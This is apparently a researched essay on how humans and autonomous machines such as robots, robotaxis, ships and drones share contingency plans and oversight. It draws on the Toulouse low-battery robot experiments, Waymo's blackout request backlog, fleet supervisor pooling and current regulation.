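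Each group had only about seven people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But the results suggest that reading a finished plan for three minutes doesn't give people the same understanding as making it. The researchers also asked who would do the remaining work if the robot were no longer available, which is the question most relevant to contingency planning, but they didn't include it in the scores they reported.

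*Plan or not* found no significant difference in awareness between students with and without a planning robot. This is weaker evidence because the students rated their own awareness in a questionnaire and did not have to recall anything. The paper also gives a *p*-value of 0.67, but its test statistic, *F*(1,17) = 3.50, corresponds to about 0.08. With only 19 students, the result doesn't rule out a real difference.

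Gombolay and colleagues recommend that people keep the main authority over planning if they are likely to have to intervene, or if their poorer performance would have serious consequences. If a person has to take over in 5% of missions, lost awareness would have to add 347/0.05 = 6,940 seconds, or nearly two hours, to each takeover to cancel the 347 seconds saved in the earlier experiment. If the person has to take over in half of all missions, about 12 minutes would be enough. Neither experiment measured how long people need to catch up, and a confused supervisor may also lose the robot.

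### The robot that drove away

Researchers in Toulouse tested what happens when a robot carries out a contingency plan while its operator is still pursuing the mission. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gave an early account. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) and *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) described the experiment in more detail.

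The operator sat in a closed room and controlled a real ground robot outdoors through its camera feed. The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to the search area and looked for a metal target. The operator then took over with a joystick to compare the short messages on the target's two sides, and had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres of the messages to read them.

While the operator was busy with this, an experimenter secretly triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started back to base by the shortest route. The operator could still take control by moving the joystick, but the robot started back again whenever they let go.

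The screen showed three alerts. The battery icon turned orange, with a "Low battery" message below it. The word "Supervised", which meant the robot was driving itself, flashed twice. The mission stage changed from "Search target" to "Back to base". The researchers used only visual alerts because they wanted to study visual attention.

The participants, who were French defence staff, should already have known all this. The researchers had told them that the robot would return to base if its battery was low, and that they should let it go immediately. Each participant had practised detecting and handling the event once, and the researchers had checked that they understood the procedure.

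Even so, most of them kept driving the robot back to the target:

| Account | Display | Participants | Continued the mission | Let the robot go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | Original | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | Original | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2012 | Original | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | Redesigned | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | Redesigned | 11 | 1 | 10 |

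The rows should not be added together, because the three papers probably describe many of the same people. All three use the same set-up and report very similar numbers.

In the 2010 account, the four participants who understood the robot's behaviour took 6 to 35 seconds to do so. Nine of the other ten were still struggling with the robot after 50 seconds. In the 2011 and 2012 papers, all participants who continued with the original display said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes on the screen.

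Looking at an alert was not enough to understand the situation. In Mercier and colleagues' eye-tracking data, seven of the ten participants who never understood it had looked at one or more alerts. All four who did understand had looked at the battery reading and at least one other alert. The word "Supervised" indicates that the robot is driving itself, but not why.

The conflict was also stressful. Dehais and colleagues found in 2012 that the heart rates of participants who kept fighting the robot were about 17 beats per minute above resting, compared with 3 for those who let it go. Those who fought it spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera picture. Those who let it go had been looking at more parts of the screen since the start of the mission. This suggests that some people are less prone to this kind of fixation, although only four participants let the robot go ahead.

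Part of the problem was that the operator could always interrupt the robot's return, and the robot always resumed it. Mercier and colleagues warn that a system becomes inefficient or even dangerous if two parties can take control from each other indefinitely. Here the robot could use up the charge it needed to get home, which is worse than either returning at once or quickly finishing the identification.

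It made sense for the robot to hold the plan, because its trigger and response were correct, and an operator who hadn't noticed the low battery would not have ordered a return. The problem was the handover, in which the robot took over the choice of response without making sure that the operator knew.

### Interrupting the operator

The researchers then changed the display but not the robot's plan. They reasoned that another alarm would be little use to an operator who was already ignoring three, so they briefly removed the camera picture the operator was watching. When the battery event occurred, the picture disappeared for one second, and a message explaining the robot's behaviour then took its place for three seconds. The picture then returned, with the message on top of it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

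In Dehais and colleagues' 2011 paper, all 11 participants with the new display noticed the battery failure and understood the robot's behavior, and 10 of them let it return. With the original display, 4 of 12 participants let the robot return. If the new display made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Other measurements were consistent with this. After the failure, participants with the new display spent 60% of their viewing time on the camera picture, compared with 91% for the others. Their heart rates were less than 2 beats per minute above resting level, compared with 11 for the others. When the picture disappeared, nine of the 11 participants looked at another part of the screen within a second, and five of these looked first at the battery gauge.

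The new display removed the picture, explained the robot's behaviour in words and stopped the robot, all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the redesign was responsible. A clear message on top of the picture might have worked just as well while leaving it visible. Dehais and colleagues regard removing information as a last resort for highly dangerous situations, since even a short loss of the picture could cause an accident.

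The one participant who kept going despite the new display understood the message but believed the battery would last. In the 2010 account, two participants continued for the same reason, one of them for 26 seconds before giving way. These people disagreed with the robot's plan, whereas most of those with the original display didn't know it had one. A better display can make operators aware of the plan, but settling a disagreement requires evidence about how much charge is left and a rule about who decides.

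### Showing the reasons beforehand

NASA tested a diversion tool with ground staff who supported aircraft with reduced crews. The tool gives its reasons before anyone acts. The staff also alerted pilots who strayed from their route or failed to respond to a cockpit warning. NASA had the software detect trouble because people are very bad at watching for rare events, and because the monitoring would take many people.

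Participants gave the table of recommended airports an average of 7.67 out of 9 for helping them decide on a diversion. One said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Another liked seeing how their own choice differed from the computer's. Such a comparison could have helped the Toulouse participants who thought the battery would last.

These ratings measure only approval, and NASA's 2018 presentation doesn't include data on how often dispatchers accepted a bad recommendation. Approval isn't enough to judge an arrangement by, since participants in the Lego experiments preferred the one in which they knew least about their team.

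NASA also expects that operators will need to step in less often as the software improves and its reliability becomes better understood. That would reduce their workload, but it would also give them less practice at intervening.

### Which results still hold

Results that depend on what the machines could do are the most likely to be out of date. The PR2 took about two minutes to fetch a kit, much slower than a person. The planner in *Plan or not* chose among only three kinds of action: moving, pushing open a door and reporting a room. The gap in planning time may also have changed, because a person who once assigned tasks on paper could now ask software for a draft and correct it.

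The Toulouse result depends much less on the technology. The robot did what its designers intended, so a more capable planner would not have prevented the conflict. The operators failed to notice or understand a change on the screen because they were concentrating on something else, and I see no obvious reason why people would be better at this today. A more capable robot could surprise its operator more often, because driving home would be only one of the ways it could depart from the original plan.

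None of these experiments used a planner based on a language model. Such a planner can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which may help, since the successful redesign in Toulouse included a short written explanation. But that explanation was true, and the robot's plan was right. It would take an experiment with deliberately faulty plans to find out whether people would catch a wrong plan that came with a fluent explanation.

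### What the tasks left out

The Toulouse participants faced their contingency within minutes of rehearsing it. Real contingencies are often rare, and an operator who last practised the procedure a year ago would probably do worse. Small experiments can also easily miss rare failures in the machine's own planning. The 24 people in the first Lego experiment completed 72 rounds, so a problem that occurs in 1% of rounds had a nearly 50% chance (0.99⁷²) of never appearing.

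Mistakes in these experiments had no serious consequences. Nobody was hurt if the team reported too few rooms, and the Toulouse robot's battery was not really failing. Higher stakes might make operators more careful, but they could also make it harder to give up the mission. Dehais and colleagues suggest that participants kept going partly because they were strongly committed to identifying the target. An operator looking at an injured person instead of a metal plate would presumably be even more committed.

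The sessions were also short, lasting about four minutes in Toulouse, 20 in the simulated search and 90 in the first Lego experiment. Most ended before boredom could have much effect, and all were far too short to measure loss of skill.

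## What happens when many robots ask for human confirmation at once?

The experiments on moving planning to machines mostly paired one person with one robot or a small team, but robotaxi companies have a few dozen people helping thousands of cars. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. When many need it at once, requests queue, and cars that could have kept driving stay stopped until someone confirms their plan. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

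### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a contingency plan, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. In some cases, however, a car first asked a remote assistance agent, who advises the car but doesn't drive it, to confirm that it was safe to cross. The car waited at the intersection until the agent replied. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

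Waymo (2026) gave the following timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
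| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the commission's rules as needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, at most 63 stops, a count that includes cars parked out of the way of traffic.

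Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars were stuck in traffic or behind other stationary vehicles, and without an expert review of each stop, it is not always clear whether the car needed help. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The stops and crossings can't be combined into a failure rate, because a car could wait several minutes at a signal and then cross it. The commission also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations, so the 96% could include cars that blocked a road for two minutes and cars that blocked it for much longer.

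SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline as well, which made it harder to get the stopped cars moved.

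The city and the company may disagree about when the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, as saying that problems with the cars started "almost immediately". If she meant around noon, Waymo had several hours' more warning than its timeline suggests. But she also mentioned gridlock as the city went dark, which could refer to the evening.

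### How a backlog grows

Waits can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can clear them. Suppose 70 agents each clear one request a minute. If the cars send 40 requests a minute, some agents are almost always free and there is hardly any waiting. If the cars send 80, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension of service in San Francisco, 550 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take about 8 minutes (550/70) to reach an agent.

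The wait depends on the fairly small difference between the rate at which requests arrive and the rate at which agents can handle them. With 80 agents instead of 70, the backlog would not keep growing. But managers get little warning from normal service, because an operation that runs smoothly at 40 requests a minute will also run fairly smoothly at 60. Even if demand falls back to 40 a minute, the 70 agents need another 18 minutes to clear the backlog of 550 requests.

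The figure of 70 agents comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about that many were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. It is not the number who were helping cars in San Francisco during the blackout. The other figures are invented. Waymo says that its agents normally reply within seconds and that most cars resolve their question before an agent answers, so its real capacity is probably higher than 70 requests a minute.

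Waiting cars also affect how fast a real backlog grows. A car stuck at one signal can't send a request about the next, which slows the growth. But it may block other cars, which then need help too. If every 100 waiting cars caused one extra request a minute, the backlog after 55 minutes would be about 730 instead of 550.

The order in which human agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some Waymo cars were blocking others in images of the blackout. If five cars are queuing at a corner, answering the fourth one first achieves nothing, because the cars ahead still block it. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays spiral, though he presents this as speculation about Waymo. The company has since confirmed a backlog, but not that it sorted requests badly.

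### How many supervisors does a fleet need?

Sharing supervisors saves a lot of labour on an ordinary day. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) simulated a day of interstate traffic in three California counties, using vehicle counts from a Wednesday in August 2018. They assumed that a self-driving car needs a human supervisor only when it is merging and could collide with another vehicle within five seconds.

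Hickert and colleagues simulated traffic in Los Angeles County with a quarter of all vehicles driving themselves, and the busiest moment of the day required 32 supervisors. When the self-driving cars shared their plans and made room for each other, 25 were enough. Giving every self-driving car its own supervisor would have taken 5,067. Across all the counties and traffic mixes in the study, cooperating cars needed over 99% fewer supervisors than they would with one per car.

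They also estimated how often a car would need a supervisor and find none free. If *a* is the average number of supervisors that the cars would occupy at one time, and *k* is the number on duty, the share of tasks that nobody supervises is

*P* = (*aᵏ*/*k*!) / Σ (*aⁱ*/*i*!), summing over *i* from 0 to *k*.

By this formula, a region that keeps five supervisors busy on average needs 11 on duty to cover 99% of its tasks. Three such regions need 33 supervisors if each has its own team, but only 24 if they share one, because one region is usually quiet while another is busy. Hickert and colleagues found that the benefit of pooling supervisors grows as the required reliability rises.

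The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but in a blackout they don't. Suppose a common cause triples the demand in all three regions. The pooled team of 24 faces enough work for 45 people and misses 49% of its tasks. The separate teams, with 33 people in total, miss 36%. The pooled team does worse because it has nine fewer people, a reduction that relied on requests being independent. If the surge hits only one region, pooling gives that region more help, but cars in the other two also have to wait.

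The saving of over 99% comes directly from the simulated traffic, so it doesn't depend on this formula. But the simulation covers one normal weekday on which cars need help only with merging, and it leaves out breaks and the time supervisors need between tasks. It supports using small teams for routine work, but is little help in estimating how many people a company needs during a blackout.

Better estimates would require companies to publish how often their cars request help. Hickert and colleagues cite press coverage from 2023 that said Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, had one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, would produce about 80 to 160 requests a minute. Waymo says its rate per mile has fallen over time, but hasn't disclosed it.

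### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

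In the queue example, a company that suspended service after 10 minutes would have 100 requests waiting instead of 550, and a delay of less than a minute and a half. The example exaggerates the benefit, because cars already on the road still have to drive to a depot or a parking space, possibly past more dark signals. Waymo also had to finish trips with passengers on board. Suspending service early mainly prevents new trips from adding to the problem.

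Waymo's timeline supports Koopman's criticism to some extent. The company was calling cars back by 3 pm because its facilities had lost power, so it knew about the outage two hours before requests surged. The risk had also been raised before. Smith notes that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency planning for automated transport, and that he and a colleague had called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo describes the blackout as a "novel challenge" and told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address.

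I don't think management and software can be separated as neatly as Koopman suggests, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design. One car may be able to wait safely at a dark signal for an answer, but the same rule can be hazardous for the city when hundreds of cars follow it. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

### Moving the decision to the car

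After the blackout, Waymo introduced two remedies. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. An automatic alarm also goes off when such requests suddenly increase. The table shows how the remedies change who does what.

| Job | During the blackout | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Waymo's engineers | Waymo's engineers |
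| Spotting a dark signal | Car | Car |
| Spotting a surge in requests | Waymo's staff | Software |
| Deciding whether to cross | An agent, if the car requested confirmation | Car, in more cases |
| Deciding whether to suspend service | Waymo's managers | Waymo's managers, with an earlier warning |
| Crossing | Car | Car |

The outage context shifts part of the decision about how to respond from the agent to the car. In the queue example, if it cuts requests from 80 a minute to 40, no backlog forms. The alarm only takes over spotting the trigger. That can save managers time, but the backlog keeps growing until they act.

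Removing a check is worthwhile if the cars usually make the right decision without it. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them followed a human confirmation. The cars may also have been too cautious and asked about signals they could have handled, which is a question about the quality of their forecasts.

When police direct traffic at a dark signal, a driver has to follow their instructions instead of treating it as a four-way stop. Officers did this at some intersections during the San Francisco blackout. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars for a software update in November 2026, partly because they struggled at intersections under manual control. A car that crosses more decisively has to be better at recognising these exceptions, since there may no longer be a human agent checking for them.

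### What happens when nobody answers

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their self-driving vehicles. None disclosed how often these people intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies' letters show that they have different plans for when an assistant answers late or not at all.

Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if remote staff fail to respond "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Zoox's letter describes a fleet-wide plan in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort. This could clear a blocked intersection,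 but it would occupy one person for each car.

Waymo says in its letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In the blackout, they also needed a fallback for delayed answers, because a car can have a good connection and still be 500th in the queue. Aurora's fallback starts when no answer arrives, so on paper it covers both cases. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a plan that works for one truck may not work for hundreds of robotaxis looking for somewhere to park at the same time.

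Markey's report emphasizes latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. This delay matters if a person is steering remotely, but when agents only answer questions, waiting for a free agent adds far more delay. The 8-minute wait in the queue example is almost 2,000 times as long as the 250-millisecond latency.

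### When the human gives the wrong answer

A prompt answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

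The car had already chosen the right response before the human check led it to the wrong one. In his report, Markey argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. He asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a foreign licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the error, because the agent was in Michigan, and the staff with foreign licences and slower connections work in the Philippines. The agent may have misread the scene, perhaps because other traffic was moving past the bus.

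A car can reject bad advice only if it has evidence of its own. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. The Austin car was less able to tell that the answer it received was wrong, because it had asked about the very thing it was unsure of.

The break-even formula from the inspection example suggests a safer rule. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one, the car should pass only if it is at least 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, sure that the bus is inactive. A "No" from an agent who is right 99% of the time would not usually be enough by itself. A "Yes" needs much less support, because a mistaken one causes only an unnecessary wait.

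Human advice can't explain all of Waymo's problems with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company had already recalled its software in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so there may be no official finding on the cause until 2027 or later.

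### Stoppages since the blackout

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. Baidu had not published a detailed cause when it resumed part of the service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

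If the commentary is right, extra agents would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars couldn't contact them. In both Wuhan and San Francisco, one event put many cars into the same fallback at the same time. Stopping in the road may be acceptable for a single car that others can drive around, but a hundred stopped cars can block the roads that rescue crews need.

Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Several ran out of charge and had to be towed (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The contingency plan would have had to start earlier, by keeping cars away from the area or sending them to charge before the crowds left, because remote advice can't recharge a battery. Better information about power cuts would not have prevented these failures either.

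Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This response was closer to what Koopman had recommended, and the early accounts identify only a few stranded cars. But the flood was an easier test of Waymo's managers than the blackout, because forecasters can see a storm coming, while a substation fire happens without warning.

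## Who answers for the plan under current rules?

Rules for ships, drones and cars all let the machine carry out its own fallback, but they differ on who is responsible when that fallback fails, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. An autonomous cargo ship still has a master, one person who is responsible for its safe operation even from an office on shore. New drone rules in the United States would shift most of the responsibility from the pilot to the operating company. California and Texas also place their robotaxi requirements on companies.

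| Job | Autonomous cargo ship | Drone under the proposed US rules | Robotaxi in California or Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Designers and the shipping company, with government approval | Operating company | Operating company, which files parts of it with the state |
| Spotting the trigger | Ship, which alerts its crew or remote operators | Drone and flight coordinator | Car; company staff or public officials for wider emergencies |
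| Choosing the response | Designers, in advance; people can override | Company, in advance; a flight coordinator can intervene | Car, sometimes with remote advice |
| Carrying it out | Ship, or the person who takes over | Mostly the drone | Car |
| Answering for the result | Master, for safe operation; other laws settle liability | Company, with a named operations supervisor | Company |

Only the robotaxi column describes binding rules. The ship code is voluntary, and the US government has not yet published its final drone rule.

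### Ships: a master on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, brought its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) into force as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), but DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO may have to revisit this timetable.

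The code distinguishes three stages of trouble. Suppose fog blinds a ship's cameras:

1. The radar still works, so the ship as a whole can operate safely. It is in a "degraded state" and may carry on.
2. The radar fails too. The ship is now outside its "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can operate safely, so it enters a fallback state that its designers defined beforehand, such as stopping and anchoring.
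3. The anchor doesn't hold, and the ship drifts. The fallback has failed, so the company's contingency plans begin, and people can adapt them to the situation.

"Contingency plan" therefore refers to a later stage here than in EASA's drone guidance.

Designers must define in advance, in a testable way, how a ship enters, stays in and recovers from each fallback state. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. If the risk assessment shows a need for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at all times. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists what triggers each fallback and contingency plan, and what happens next. Another document describes how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. Before the ship sails, these two documents together should show who holds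 most of the five jobs.

The ship should alert its crew or remote operators when it enters a fallback state or needs to enter one but can't. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The original display in the Toulouse experiment did not meet this standard.

People must also be able to override the navigation system. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and work independently of the system it overrides. Before taking control, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, but the code doesn't define ample time in seconds. Operators should also be prepared to take over at any time, which is a lot to ask given how quickly people's attention fades when they monitor a machine.

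An override from shore also needs a working connection. If the connection fails, the ship can enter a fallback state by itself, but a master on shore remains responsible for a ship they can no longer direct. This can happen only when nobody is on board, because a master should be on board whenever anyone else is.

IMO sets no maximum number of ships per remote operator, but there must be enough staff for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. A robotaxi company with only enough remote staff for an ordinary day would not meet this standard. A government may also need to review its approval if a shore centre that controls one ship takes on a second.

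### Drones: from the pilot to the company

Under current US rules for small drones, the remote pilot is responsible for the whole flight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight (FAA, 2025). The proposal drew more than a million comments.

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It may therefore divide responsibility differently from the proposed rule.

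Under the proposal, the company rather than an individual pilot would be mainly responsible for compliance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Beyond Line of Sight* that staff would not need a traditional pilot's certificate because the company would be responsible for training them. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee safety across its flights. Flight coordinators would monitor individual flights and intervene if necessary, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. The FAA reasons that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025).

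The proposal leaves much of the contingency planning to the company. The company would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, prepare procedures for lost communications, and identify and reduce hazards along the route, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. It would then set the policy for what a drone does when its signal drops, rather than leaving that choice to the pilot.

The FAA's draft rule is less clear about how many drones one person may oversee. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve proposals to fly several drones. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the draft inconsistent about how closely supervisors must watch highly automated fleets.

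The proposal would also make some pilots outside the team responsible for avoiding collisions. In some areas, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, and CSIS points out that drones there would not need equipment to detect such aircraft. The pilot of an old light aircraft, for example, would have to spot a small drone and avoid it. Pilots' organisations argue that drone operators, as the newcomers, should bear this responsibility. The FAA reopened comments on the right-of-way rules in January 2026, so this part of the proposal may have changed.

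### Robotaxis: when the car has no driver

SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels differ in who performs the fallback:

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Human, with increasing assistance | Human |
| 3 | Car, in certain conditions | Human, when the car requests it |
| 4 | Car, in certain conditions | Car |
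| 5 | Car, wherever a human could drive | Car |

Level 3 makes the hardest demand on people. The human doesn't have to watch the road while the car is driving, but must be ready to take over when the car signals. A few seconds' warning may not be enough, as the example of drivers approaching a curve showed.

Robotaxis such as Waymo's operate at level 4, so the car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car waiting at a dark traffic light may meet that definition while blocking an ambulance. IMO's definition of a good fallback is broader because it includes harm to others nearby. SAE's levels also describe only who performs the fallback, so who is liable if it goes wrong is a question for the law.

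In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis are safe enough for public roads, while the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how it reviews contingency plans. In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's expansion to more of the state, the commission's staff asked how the company would keep riders safe during operational disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. It also has a tool that lets support staff arrange another ride when a trip is interrupted. The staff approved the updated safety plan on 14 August.

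San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The commission's staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest because the DMV oversees road safety and the review covered only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. As a result, the commission examined the plan mainly for its effects on passengers, although the most serious known delays in the blackout affected people outside the cars.

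Another California law, Assembly Bill 1777, deals more directly with emergencies on the road. Legislators passed it in 2024, and its main duties are due to start in July 2026. Robotaxi companies must maintain an emergency telephone line for first responders. If an emergency official asks a company to keep an area clear, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Officials can therefore trigger a plan for the whole fleet without waiting for the company's managers to notice a problem. But the deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and stuck cars may take much longer to leave. The telephone line is also of little use if callers can't reach anyone quickly, as happened in the blackout.

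Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes requirements for licences and emergency response plans, and stronger state oversight. Under the state's 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, companies must also certify that their cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. Both states place these duties on the company rather than on the remote assistants who advise its cars.

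### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can shield an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, whose automation handed control to the pilots in confusing conditions.

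The argument is that automation takes away much of a person's practice, information and time to act, but leaves them formally in charge. After an accident, it is easy to find something they failed to do. Blaming them is unfair and can distract from design faults, which then remain for the next operator.

The master of the drifting ship could be in this position. Designers chose the fallback, a government approved it, and a lost connection could prevent a master on shore from overriding it. Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that IMO's code makes the master responsible for operating the ship safely but doesn't decide who is legally liable for an accident. A court could still find that the master did nothing wrong. He sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility without the information, time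 and authority to carry it out. Removing the master would not be easy, because the law of the sea already requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why it can be hard to decide whether an operator was a moral crumple zone. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

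The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber could also have prevented it, because it had given a single person the job of monitoring a car that usually drove itself, which people do badly. However, only the driver faced criminal punishment.

The public may judge such cases in a similar way. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about crashes in which a human and a car shared control. The title gives their main result. Participants judged short descriptions, whereas courts have more evidence and more time.

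### What a named person can still do

One reply to Elish is that people can influence an accident long before it happens. The master may be unable to stop the drifting ship but could have delayed the voyage because of the fog. Under IMO's code, the ship's navigation system can't use a voyage plan until the master approves it. Someone who expects to answer for the voyage has a reason to study the forecast, test the override and ask what the ship will do if the connection fails.

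DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot from Part 108, partly because of accountability. It argues that aviation safety depends on proven roles and that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous new term. The objection has some merit, since a company can have good procedures that nobody checks before a particular flight. But the person named as accountable needs only enough training to recognise a bad plan and the authority to cancel the flight, and doesn't have to be a pilot in the traditional sense.

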